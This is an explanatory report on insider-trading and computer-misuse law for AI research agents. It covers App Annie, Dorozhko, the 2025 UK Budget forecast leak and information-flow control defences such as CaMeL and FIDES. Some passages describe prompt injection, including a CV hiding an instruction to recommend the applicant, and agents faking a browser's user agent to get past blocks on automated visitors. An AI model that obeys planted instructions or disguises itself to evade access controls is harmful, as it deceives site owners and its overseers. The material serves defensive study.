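### What a suspicious subscriber would have risked

The SEC called the subscribers "unknowing" and charged none of them in the order. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie* warns that an investor who knowingly bought data the vendor had no authority to share would also risk a fraud action.

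Past tipping cases suggest how the SEC might pursue a subscriber. App Annie had agreed to keep the companies' figures confidential, and under Rule 10b5-2 such an agreement creates a duty. It broke that duty for money, which is a much clearer benefit than résumé advice. A subscriber who knew all this would look a lot like a tippee, and their main remaining defense would be that the estimates were too rough to be material.

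A fund that only suspected the estimates were altered is harder to judge than one that knew. Suppose an analyst noticed in mid-2017 that estimates for known Connect users had suddenly become more accurate while the others hadn't. Either cheating or a legitimate new model fitted to Connect users' data could explain that. If the analyst had asked, a salesperson would probably have given a reassuring answer and believed it, because Schmitt hid the alterations from the sales staff. A fund that kept that answer in writing would have had a decent defence on scienter, while one that noticed the pattern and chose not to ask would have been in a worse position, particularly in a civil case.

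The SEC could also target a fund's procedures. Kelly Koscuiszka, a lawyer for private funds, expected that enforcement would probably focus on how funds deal with data sellers, as well as on insider trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alt Data Firms Face Heat From SEC, Clients After App Annie Case*. Another lawyer quoted there, Avi Gesser, thought that SEC scrutiny could threaten whole trading algorithms if they turned out to use MNPI. A research agent has the same weakness, because cancelling the subscription wouldn't remove the tainted figures from its saved notes, its old forecasts or any model the fund had trained on them.

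### What SEC examiners found at investment firms

On 26 April 2022 the SEC's examination staff published a risk alert, SEC's *Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Issues* (2022), about weaknesses they had seen at investment advisers. Akin Gump's *SEC Division of Examinations (Finally) Speaks on Alternative Data* (2022) quotes three concerning alternative data:

- Some advisers checked vendors in an "ad hoc and inconsistent" way, or kept poor records of what they had checked.
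- Some had no policy for assessing the data itself, even after they became aware of red flags about its sources. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Flags Deficiencies in Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Practices* adds that this included the terms and legal obligations under which somebody had collected it.
- Some had a policy and didn't follow it. They checked only some of their vendors, or couldn't produce documents to show that they had followed the policy consistently. Others checked a vendor at the start but had no system for deciding when to check again.

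App Annie shows why funds need to repeat their checks. A fund that examined its methods in 2016 and did not check again would not have known about the error-halving. The staff also wrote that alternative data "does not necessarily contain MNPI", so they weren't treating every purchased data set as suspect. Their alert records what examiners saw and isn't a rule.

### Few cases since

The SEC doesn't appear to have brought a second fraud case against an alternative data vendor by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that vendors behave well, because the agency has been bringing fewer cases overall. It brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, down from 583 the year before, and the current commissioners are less likely to pursue novel theories, according to the National Law Review. But SEC examiners' priorities for fiscal 2026 include the oversight of AI tools and alternative data,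 according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities*.

Private suits haven't settled much either. In 2020 consumers sued Yodlee, which collects bank transaction data, accusing it of secretly selling their records. Yodlee replied that users had consented and that it had anonymised what it sold (Law360's *Clark v. Yodlee, Inc. et al*). In January 2025 the judge threw out most of the remaining claims. Those that survived were for invasion of privacy under California law, over Yodlee's indefinite storage of bank information (MLex's *US judge allows only California privacy claims to proceed* (2025)). A fund can't learn much from the case about whether it may trade on bank data it buys.

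In Lowenstein Sandler's *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026), a survey of 107 people at private fund managers, 90% said their firms used alternative data, up from 67% a year earlier. In a survey this small, such a large increase may partly reflect who answered.

### How a total can give away one company's figure

App Annie promised to anonymise and aggregate its data. National Law Review's *Implications of SEC's Scrutiny of Data Use Representations* points out that this data was confidential corporate information, not personal data. Anonymising usually means removing people's names, which does nothing to protect a company. Removing company names isn't enough either when everyone in the industry knows which restaurant app is the biggest.

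Aggregation is supposed to hide each company's figure inside a total, and it works only if no company dominates. Suppose a vendor publishes monthly app revenue for two groups of five restaurant chains and names none of them. Our chain is in one of the groups. An analyst can guess the combined revenue of the other four chains to within 25%, perhaps from their rankings and menu prices, and subtracts that from the total:

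| | Chain dominates | Chains are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's actual app revenue | $8 million | $2 million |
| Other four together | $2 million | $8 million |
| Total the vendor publishes | $10 million | $10 million |
| Analyst's guess for the other four | $1.5–2.5 million | $6–10 million |
| What that implies for the chain | $7.5–8.5 million | $0–4 million |

In the first group, a poor guess about the small chains still gives the big one's revenue to within about 6%, but an equally poor guess is useless in the second. Both groups contain five companies, so both would pass a rule that every total must cover at least five.

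Changes are even easier to estimate. Suppose the first group's total rises to $10.8 million the next month and the small chains grew by between 0% and 10%. The big chain then took between $8.6 million and $8.8 million. If the analyst knows the chain's $8 million starting point from something it has already published, they can calculate that it grew by 7.5% to 10%.

Overlapping tables can reveal the figure exactly. If the vendor also sells a total for the four small chains, perhaps in a table of privately owned companies, anyone can subtract $2 million from $10 million. A person might never compare the two tables, but an agent that downloads everything the vendor sells could do it in seconds.

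It is unclear whether the fund could trade on the $8 million. If the chain had agreed to the publication of totals, the subtraction looks like ordinary analysis. But if the vendor's terms promise that nobody can identify a company's data, selling such a total arguably breaks that promise, and the fund's licence may forbid it to work out individual figures. The agent can test for the problem without working out an unpublished figure by trying the subtraction on past months for which the chain has already reported its app revenue. If the results are close to the reported figures, a lawyer should look at the data before the agent uses the current month.

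### Checking a vendor from its documents

Many of the questions that a compliance officer asks a data vendor are about documents, and an agent can read those. Lowenstein Sandler's *Key Considerations for Alternative Data and AI Vendors to Investment Firms* advises vendors to have a questionnaire ready, with redacted copies of the agreements or privacy notices under which they collected the data. With those and the fund's own licence, an agent could work through the following:

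| Question | What the agent can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent:** did the people or companies behind the data agree to its sale? | Dated terms of service, privacy notices, supplier contracts | That these are the complete terms and the vendor keeps to them |
| **Permitted use:** may the fund trade on the data, and may an AI system process it? | The fund's licence and any limits in the supplier contracts | That the vendor had the right to grant the licence |
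| **Exclusivity:** who else gets the data, and when? | Clauses on exclusive or early access | How many others actually receive it |
| **Delay:** has the company already reported the period that the data covers? | Dates in the data and the company's reporting calendar | That the vendor dated the data correctly |
| **Aggregation:** can anyone recover one company's figure? | Group sizes, overlapping tables, tests on past months | What the vendor does to the numbers before delivery |

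Permission to trade on data is separate from permission to use it with AI. Davis Polk, a law firm, advises companies that supply data to say in the contract whether anyone may trade on it (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Davis Polk Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider*). A licence may also restrict what AI systems can do with the data. The firms in Lowenstein Sandler's survey reported more such restrictions, particularly on training models. An agent could therefore hold data that an analyst may trade on but the agent shouldn't read.

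A fund that is the only buyer of a dataset can hardly argue that the data is public. This matters most in the European Union, because insider dealing rules there don't require a breach of duty.

Delay may become more important if companies report less often. Today a fund that buys January's figures in early February is about three months ahead of the chain's quarterly report. *Will SEC reporting proposal supercharge alt data providers?* (Raman Jones and Jheeta, 2026) discusses an SEC proposal to let companies opt out of quarterly reporting. If the chain reported every six months, the fund would be about six months ahead.

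An agent checking for consent would probably have approved App Annie, because its terms of service were real and appropriately worded and its answers to questionnaires were reassuring. Asking for its written policy on public companies' data would have revealed more. App Annie had no such policy until April 2017, and afterwards the text contradicted what its sales staff were saying, so an agent that compared the two could have caught the staff's lie.

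It couldn't have caught the alterations, because the engineers didn't document them. Proskauer's *Hedge Funds Big Data Breakfast* (2021) suggests paying attention to who answers the questions, which might have helped here. The sales staff didn't know about the alterations, but the chief data scientist had refused a request to build error-halving. A contractual warranty would have given subscribers a claim against App Annie and some evidence of good faith, but it wouldn't have changed how the estimates were made. An agent's report on a vendor should therefore separate what the agent found in the documents from what the vendor told it, and give the name and job of each person who answered.

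## Unpublished pages and restricted websites: Business Wire, Dorozhko and the UK Budget forecast

A fund that distrusts its vendors can have its own agent scrape web pages, meaning collect them automatically, but it then can't blame a supplier if the agent opens pages it shouldn't. Most scraping collects material that companies want people to read. The hard cases are pages that an organisation has loaded onto a server but not yet released, and pages that it shows only to some visitors. An outsider who trades on such a page has usually broken no duty to anyone, so in the United States a fraud case against him tends to depend on whether he lied to get it.

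### The Estonian clients of Business Wire

Business Wire distributes companies' press releases to newsrooms and investors. In June 2004 an Estonian investment bank, Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann, became a client and got access to its secure client website. The SEC (2005) alleged that the bank joined only to get this access. Two of its staff, Oliver Peek and Kristjan Lepik, then allegedly used a "spider", a program that works through a website automatically, to reach other clients' unreleased announcements and their scheduled release times. The SEC counted more than 360 announcements from over 200 American companies, including news of mergers and earnings. The defendants bought shares or bet against them ahead of the news, and used options to increase their profits, which the SEC put at $7.8 million or more since January 2005.

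All three defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment by Consent Against Defendant Kristjan Lepik* (2006), Lepik agreed to repay $551,958 plus $10,181 in interest, and his penalty was only $15,000 because of his cooperation and his finances. The SEC's *Court Issues Final Judgment by Consent Against Defendants Oliver Peek* (2007) lists $13 million in repaid profits and a $1.35 million penalty for Peek, and another $650,000 paid by the bank. The earlier $7.8 million figure was a minimum, and the SEC had also accused the defendants of doing much the same to other distributors.

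No court had to decide whether any of this was deceptive. In the SEC's account, the bank's clearest lie was pretending to be an ordinary customer. A genuine customer whose spider happened to reach the same pages would not have told that lie. But that customer might have promised Business Wire to keep what it saw confidential, and trading on the information would then breach a duty, as O'Hagan's trading did.

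### Lying to a computer and breaking into one

In early October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, put $42,500 into a new online brokerage account. IMS Health was due to publish its third-quarter earnings at 5 p.m. on 17 October and had hired Thomson Financial to put them online. A hacker tried repeatedly from 8:06 that morning to get the report from Thomson's secure server and succeeded at 2:15 p.m., minutes after Thomson received it. At 2:52 Dorozhko began spending nearly his whole deposit on IMS put options, which gain value when the share price falls. IMS reported earnings per share 28% below analysts' expectations, and its shares fell by about 28% the next morning. Within six minutes of the market opening he had sold all the options for a profit of $286,456.59, nearly seven times what he had paid.

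His broker noticed and told the SEC, which accused him of being the hacker. The trial judge, Naomi Reice Buchwald, refused to keep his money frozen. She read *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan* as requiring a breach of duty in every case, and Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS, Thomson or the people he traded with. She also pointed out that, although it had always been possible to steal documents from a bank, no federal court in more than seventy years had applied section 10(b) to someone who simply stole information and traded on it.

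The Second Circuit disagreed in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). Judge Cabranes wrote that the Supreme Court's cases had all concerned silence, which is fraud only when someone has a duty to speak. Lying can be fraud without such a duty, because everyone in commerce is obliged not to mislead. The Fifth Circuit had interpreted those cases as Buchwald did, so a trader sued in Texas might get a different ruling.

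Cabranes wrote that misrepresenting one's identity to get information that is otherwise off limits, and then stealing it, is "plainly deceptive". But he didn't hold that all hacking is fraud, because exploiting a weakness in the code might be "mere theft", which section 10(b) doesn't cover. He sent the case back for Buchwald to decide which had happened. She granted the SEC summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in March 2010, according to the SEC (2010).

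The line between hacking by deceit and hacking through a flaw in the code is thin. Buchwald described hackers as people who "trick, circumvent, or bypass" security, and only "trick" implies deceit. Using a stolen password is probably deceptive, even if a server has no beliefs and can't itself be deceived, because it abuses the company's decision about whom to let in. A flaw in the code lets a stranger in without anyone having said anything untrue. Justice Blackmun's complaint about *Dirks* applies here too, because the investor on the other side of the trade loses the same amount either way.

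Traders can be convicted for trading on hacked information even if someone else did the hacking. Vitaly Korchevsky and Vladislav Khalupsky traded for years on unreleased press releases that intermediaries had bought from hackers. The profits exceeded $18 million, according to FindLaw's *United States v. Khalupsky*. The Second Circuit affirmed their convictions in *United States v. Korchevsky* (2021). The charges included conspiracy to commit wire fraud and computer intrusions as well as securities fraud, so prosecutors did not have to rely on section 10(b) alone.

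### What this means for a crawler

The fund's agent might reach a login page on the restaurant chain's website for suppliers. If it signs in with a supplier's password, or if the fund registers as a supplier when it has nothing to sell, the fund has misrepresented who it is. That is close to the conduct Cabranes called plainly deceptive. An agent that signs in honestly with the fund's own account may still accept terms that include a promise of confidentiality, and under Rule 10b5-2 such a promise can create the duty that was missing in Dorozhko's case.

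Hiding the agent's identity is harder to classify. Programs that request web pages normally send a label, called a user agent, that names the software, but many crawlers send the label of an ordinary browser instead. The false label gains the agent nothing off limits if the site would have shown the page to anybody, but if the site blocks automated visitors, the agent gets access by deceptively passing as a person. Nobody seems to have tested this in an insider trading case. The fund's knowledge would also matter, since its managers may not know what label their software sends.

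Changing a web address looks like the least deceptive way to reach an unpublished page. An agent that finds last quarter's results at one address and requests the same address with a new date has made no claim about who it is or what it may read. In the Second Circuit's terms, this is at most theft. One day in November 2025, thousands of people got the unreleased UK Budget forecast in roughly this way.

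### The Budget forecast of 26 November 2025

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces Britain's official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. It publishes its *Economic and fiscal outlook*, which sets out the effects of each Budget, once the Chancellor, the finance minister, has finished presenting the Budget to Parliament. On 26 November, about an hour before Chancellor Rachel Reeves was due to speak, a web developer started uploading the forecast to what everyone involved thought was a private draft area.

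The address followed the pattern of earlier forecasts, and the site didn't ask for a password. BBC journalists guessed the address that morning. According to the BBC (2025), the OBR's investigation found that the OBR had known people might guess the address but assumed its publishing software would keep them out. A plug-in had created a link that bypassed this protection, and the server wasn't set up to block access to the file. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who advised the investigators, explains in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress* that the software normally hides future publications with authentication rather than an obscure address.

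The investigators reported 43 early downloads on 1 December, but they had only some of the records because a separate company was serving stored copies of the file to visitors. The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), which used that company's logs, gives a total of at least 24,701, apparently including partial downloads. The logs show about 22,400 full downloads before the OBR restored the file that afternoon.

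| Time (GMT) | What happened | Full downloads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November, 15:22 | Somebody first requests the file, which isn't there yet | 0 |
| 26 November, 11:35 | First successful download | 1 |
| 11:41 | Reuters reports that tax rises will raise £26.1 billion by 2029–30 | About 13, including two app previews |
| 11:52 | Treasury officials tell the OBR which address is exposed | Not given |
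| 12:07 | The developer renames the file | 20,547 |
| 12:34 | Reeves begins her speech | Not given |
| 13:38 | Reeves finishes | 22,347 |

Someone had been checking repeatedly for the file. Of the 534 requests that failed before the upload, 520 carried the same unusual user agent and came from four internet addresses at one service provider. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, with two breaks of several hours, and the NCSC thinks it highly likely that a program was making them. The first successful download then came from one of those four addresses. At that rate, a program would find a new file within 90 seconds after it appeared, and in well under a minute on average.

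Nobody can tell from the logs who ran the program. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) calls it a reasonable working hypothesis that a single person or organisation was behind the 520 requests, but accepts that nobody can prove it. Frequent requests aren't suspicious in themselves, because a news agency that wants to be first with an official release might check for it every minute, although these checks began the afternoon before. The NCSC points out that user agents are easy to fake, so the shared user agent is only moderately good evidence that the requests had a single source.

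### The earlier access in March

The same thing had happened at the Spring Statement on 26 March 2025, and hardly anyone noticed. The OBR's investigators found one early download of that forecast. The NCSC found 16, all from one service provider between 12:38 and 12:49, while Reeves was still speaking. Three were WhatsApp previews, so somebody was probably sharing the link.

HM Treasury notes that Reuters has publicly said it obtained the March forecast early, and reproduces alerts that Reuters sent between 12:44 and 13:01 that day. The logs did not support an earlier suggestion that the access came from inside the public sector. The NCSC couldn't check any previous forecasts because records were kept for no more than a year. The faulty setting had been in place since at least January 2023, though the OBR used less predictable web addresses before October 2024.

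If a fund's agent had found the March forecast, the agent might have used it without anyone at the fund realising it was still under embargo. By 12:45 the Chancellor had been announcing its contents for some minutes, and a file that opens normally looks published. An agent therefore also needs to know the official release time.

### Trading and the regulator

There is no public evidence that anyone traded on the November forecast before Reuters reported it. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because the NCSC studied web logs, which can't show who bought or sold government bonds. The first download came nearly six minutes before the 11:41 alert. A person could hardly have read a 203-page document in that time, but an agent could have found the borrowing figures in seconds.

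Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked into the leak and took no enforcement action. On 3 December the FCA (2025) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had not opened an enforcement investigation and was considering the OBR's findings. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, appeared before the committee two weeks later, and Professional Adviser's *FCA chief* reports that there had been no allegations of market abuse over the leak by then. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from FCA on information handling, dated 6 July 2026* (2026) quotes a letter in which Rathi wrote that the FCA had "found no basis for further action with regards to market abuse".

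Rathi's reasons included repairs to the OBR's publishing system and the training the FCA had given OBR staff. Those are reasons for leaving the OBR alone and have little to do with whether someone traded at 11:36, so a fund shouldn't take the letter as approval for trading on the next such file.

The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on the day the investigators reported. The NCSC recommended moving market-sensitive publications to GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has tools for handling embargoed documents. Under interim arrangements, the OBR now uses both GOV.UK and its own website (OBR, 2026).

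### Was the forecast public at 11:36?

Anyone with a browser could have read the forecast at 11:36, but almost nobody knew that. Under the SEC's dissemination test, it was plainly not public yet. It was also not public under the price test if bond prices hadn't yet reflected its contents, and with so few downloads they probably hadn't.

British law is less clear. Under the FCA's guidance on observation, a fund could argue that its agent looked at an unlocked page. But that guidance doesn't cover observation that infringes confidentiality, and the contents were confidential until the Chancellor finished speaking. The OBR (2025) says only that it "inadvertently made it possible" to reach the forecast too early. *Inside information*, an FCA note for public bodies, lists the OBR's forecast as a possible example of inside information and accepts a website as a proper route for publication if the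 material appears there "in an accessible way". An unannounced file with no link to it hardly meets that standard. A fund that traded at 11:36 would have been taking a serious risk, because insider dealing in Britain doesn't require a breach of duty or a lie.

Within minutes, the Reuters alert and the many posts that followed from about 11:50 had made the main figures public, however they had got out, and a fund could then trade on a tax figure it had read in the news. Details deep in the document, such as those on page 150, may have taken longer to become public. At 12:24 the site received 7,173 requests for the file and met four of them, so the document was nearly impossible to get there, though the news had spread widely by then. The FCA's note now advises bodies that publish inside information by accident to leave it up, to avoid a disorderly market.

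Suppose our restaurant chain uploads its quarterly results at 3:30 for release at 4:00, and the fund's agent finds them at a guessable address at 3:31. The results are material and nonpublic. In the United States, the SEC would still struggle to prove insider trading under section 10(b), because the fund owes the chain no duty and the agent has told no lie. If the page announced a tender offer instead, Rule 14e-3 would probably forbid the trade, since the rule requires neither a breach of duty nor a lie. In Britain or the European Union, trading on the results before 4:00 would probably be insider dealing if the fund knew or ought to have known that the chain hadn't released them.

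### Computer misuse, website terms and fraud

Scraping that isn't securities fraud can still break other laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer misuse, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database hadn't violated the act. He was allowed to use the database, and his bad motive didn't change that. By that reasoning, Nan Huang's searches at Capital One probably weren't computer misuse either, although trading on the results was securities fraud.

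The Ninth Circuit applied similar thinking to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and carried on after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought the act's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can see without a password.

An unlisted page falls between a public profile and a locked database. In the best-known case, Andrew Auernheimer was convicted after he and a friend collected about 114,000 iPad users' email addresses from AT&T by changing a number in a web address. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers count or whether a written policy can also put information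 off limits. Guilt under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends partly on whether the person knew the access was unauthorised, and someone who fetches a document widely known to be under embargo may struggle to deny knowing.

Website terms are a matter of contract. Although hiQ did well on computer misuse, the trial judge later held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against it. By contrast, in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't bar a company from scraping public pages while logged out. A site owner can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to keep away from certain pages. In December 2025 a New York judge, ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's copyright suit against OpenAI, compared such a file to a keep-off-the-grass sign and held that it didn't control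 access in the sense that copyright law requires.

Breaking a website's terms isn't securities fraud in itself. A ban on copying protects the site's business but doesn't require anyone to keep the content secret, and someone who breaks a promise didn't necessarily lie when making it. That changes if the terms require confidentiality, or if the fund accepts them without intending to follow them.

The American position is roughly as follows, leaving tender offers aside:

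| What the agent does | Computer misuse? | Breach of terms? | Securities fraud if the fund trades on MNPI it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes an open page without logging in | Unlikely | Only if the fund agreed to terms that cover it | Unlikely |
| Uses the fund's own login for a page the login covers | Unlikely | Depends on the permitted use | Possible if the fund promised confidentiality |
| Gets in under a false identity | Likely | Likely | Likely |
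| Finds an unreleased page at a guessable address | Unsettled | Depends on the terms | Doubtful without a lie |

AI agents complicate the second row because the software uses a login that belongs to a person. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit temporarily put the order on hold.

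A research agent that signs in to a subscription site as one of the fund's analysts is in a similar position. If the site has barred AI agents, the fund may be breaking its contract and, on Chesney's reasoning, the computer misuse act. A fraud charge modelled on Dorozhko's would be much weaker, because the analyst was entitled to read the same pages, so the disguise gave the fund no information it couldn't already have had. The charge would be stronger if the agent read thousands of pages that the site had agreed to show the analyst only one at a time, since the fund would have used a false identity to get something the site was holding back.

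## How an agent could judge whether a finding is prohibited

An agent that finds an unreleased page has to decide what to do with it before any court rules on the matter. No court or regulator has approved a procedure for this. The one below combines the facts that decided the earlier cases. It isn't settled law, and a lawyer could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere.

### Four questions and three outcomes

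The agent asks the same questions about every source:

| Question | What the agent looks for | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Is it public? | Wide release, a release time that has passed, or something anyone could observe | The Budget forecast |
| How did the agent reach it? | A false identity, a borrowed password, a way round a block | Dorozhko |
| What duty or restriction comes with it? | An employer's secret, a confidentiality agreement, licence terms, a paid tip | O'Hagan, Dirks, App Annie |
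| How much does it improve a forecast made from public information? | The fall in the forecast's error | Huang |

The answers lead to one of three outcomes:

- **Use it** if it is public. Also use it if it is nonpublic but nobody lied to get it, nobody seems to have breached a duty by sharing it, and no contract forbids the trade. A branch manager's remark about slow Tuesdays passes too, even if the manager shouldn't have made it, because it is trivial.
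- **Set it aside** if a contract forbids this use and the source would hardly change the forecast, or if a cover page reveals the restriction before the agent has read the contents. The agent then carries on without it.
- **Stop and refer it to a person** if it is nonpublic, would noticeably change the forecast, and either shows signs of a breach or has an origin the agent can't establish. Deception always goes to a person, however trivial the fact, because the access may have been illegal in itself. So does any nonpublic document about a tender offer, since Rule 14e-3 doesn't require a breach.

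The person should be a lawyer or compliance officer who doesn't trade. Setting a source aside isn't enough once the agent has read something material, because the SEC's test is whether the trader was aware of the information. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that tools that explain a model's reasoning may not protect a firm where knowing possession is enough for liability.

In Europe, Britain and Australia, the agent should refer anything nonpublic that would noticeably change the forecast, even if nobody breached a duty.

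### Labels that stay with the data

An agent can answer these questions at the end of a job only if it recorded the relevant facts at the start. Michael and colleagues suggest that firms track each restricted data set's source, the limits on its use, the securities affected, the people and systems that may see it, and the date it arrived. The date matters because old information is less likely to be material. An engineer can attach these details to the data as a provenance label.

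*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a database that stores each item's identifier, its content, the website it came from, and a list of the earlier items that went into it. A compliance officer could use such a list to trace a forecast of "4% above consensus" back to a particular call transcript.

A fund's label needs to include the full address, whether the agent followed a link or guessed the address, and the official release time, because the website's name alone doesn't separate published pages from unreleased ones. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that tracks information for AI agents, gives each network endpoint a single label, so it would label a company's published results and its unreleased draft identically if both were on the same server.

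When an agent combines two items, the result inherits the restrictions of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Permitted uses work the same way. If a fund may use a card panel for trading or internal reports, and a deal file for valuing a bid or internal reports, it may use a forecast made from both only for internal reports.

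Under the rules in *SPA* (2026), a model's output takes on the combined labels of its inputs, and processing can't make it less confidential. An agent that condenses an expert call into "industry checks" would therefore have to pass on the call's restrictions. In a hypothetical example in *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025), a bank's internal assistant tells the trading team that another division's client will sign an acquisition next week. The same rule could prevent this leak because the traders wouldn't be on the deal's list of readers.

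### What CaMeL and FIDES do

Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control. Recent work applies it mostly to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading the text will obey them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as restricted Python code. The other reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before each tool call.

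According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks for systems of this type.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels every message and tool result. If a result would make the agent's working context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. An isolated model can answer narrow questions about the variable's contents. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

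A fund could use the same design to keep a suspicious document away from the model that makes forecasts. The isolated model would check whether the document has a release time and whether that time has passed, and the forecasting model would never read the revenue figure.

But a policy suited to preventing prompt injection can fail badly at protecting inside information. FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer out of a restricted context because one bit is too little to hold a hidden instruction. A yes-or-no answer to "Will the restaurant chain beat consensus?", though, gives a trader most of what they want to know.

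Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file about the chain and then looks up the price of the chain's call options. A manager who can see the agent's tool calls learns something about the file even if the agent never reports its contents.

### Why inheriting every label is too strict

If the agent labels the remark about slow Tuesdays "nonpublic" and applies that label to every conclusion that uses the remark, the whole forecast for the chain becomes off limits because of a fact no investor would care about, even though the mosaic theory permits this kind of research. Within a few weeks, so many of the agent's saved notes would carry the label that it could hardly report anything.

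Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in teams of agents, without using a language model. Once a simulated agent had handled something sensitive, all its later work counted as sensitive. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But labels still spread in the best possible layout, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that these systems also need a safe way to remove them.

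To judge a finding, an agent could keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced its answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for a less restricted set of documents that supports the answer almost as well, then has the model write the answer again from that set alone. In a test of 64 questions, each with 14 documents, the method found exactly the right combinations of documents for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked for at most 13%. The models were from the old Llama 2 family, and the larger one was much better at this than the smaller, so a current model might do considerably better. Even if the method picks the wrong documents, the new answer can't contain anything from the excluded ones.

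Other methods measure influence inside the model. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of a passage and estimates, in bits, how much the output changes. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a $200,000 salary. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria.

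In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that scores of this type shrink towards zero when a model is nearly certain of its output, even if the passage determined that output. Their own tool uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of a text. When they set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that influenced an output, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. That reduction is useful, but at the same miss rate, if 1,000 restricted facts influenced a fund's reports in a year, about ten would lose their labels.

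The legal test also isn't whether a finding influenced the report. A trivial remark can shape a report's wording without being material, and under the awareness standard, a trader who knew a material nonpublic fact can be liable even without using it.

The law suggests a simpler rule for removing labels. Michael and colleagues write that nonpublic information may be part of a mosaic if it is immaterial and carries no restriction that would make the trade improper. A conclusion should therefore inherit the contractual limits on every input, however small, but inherit the label "nonpublic, possible breach" only from material inputs.

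The agent shouldn't have the last word on materiality in doubtful cases. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets automated classifiers block or escalate a release but never approve one. Kolluri and colleagues left automatic removal of confidentiality labels out of their agent, Prudentia, because whether removal is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

Prudentia requires human approval only when it can't establish that an action complies with policy. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. It also lets a person approve a source once instead of approving every action that follows from it. A fund's lawyer could approve a card panel's licence once for a whole year of forecasts. The experiment assumed that the person would approve every request, but compliance officers reject some.

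### Why judging each piece alone is too lax

No investor would care about one card payment at one restaurant. An agent that checked Capital One's records one payment at a time would approve every one, and could then add them up into the totals that Huang traded on.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether AI agents notice this problem. They gave each defending agent a table that was harmless on its own, such as one matching customer numbers to names or one matching them to purchases. A questioning agent then tried to combine the defenders' answers, for example to learn that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring his heart. The questioning agent had a correct plan from the start, so the result depended on whether the defenders stopped it.

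Across 119 scenarios, Patil and colleagues compared several defences. In the simplest, each defender just reasoned step by step before answering. In another, it also worked out what the questioner might be trying to learn. In a third, the defenders pooled their histories and voted, and a single objection blocked the answer. The table gives the share of sensitive attempts that each defence blocked, then the share of harmless ones that succeeded:

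| Defending model | Step-by-step reasoning | Guessing the questioner's aim | Pooled history and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

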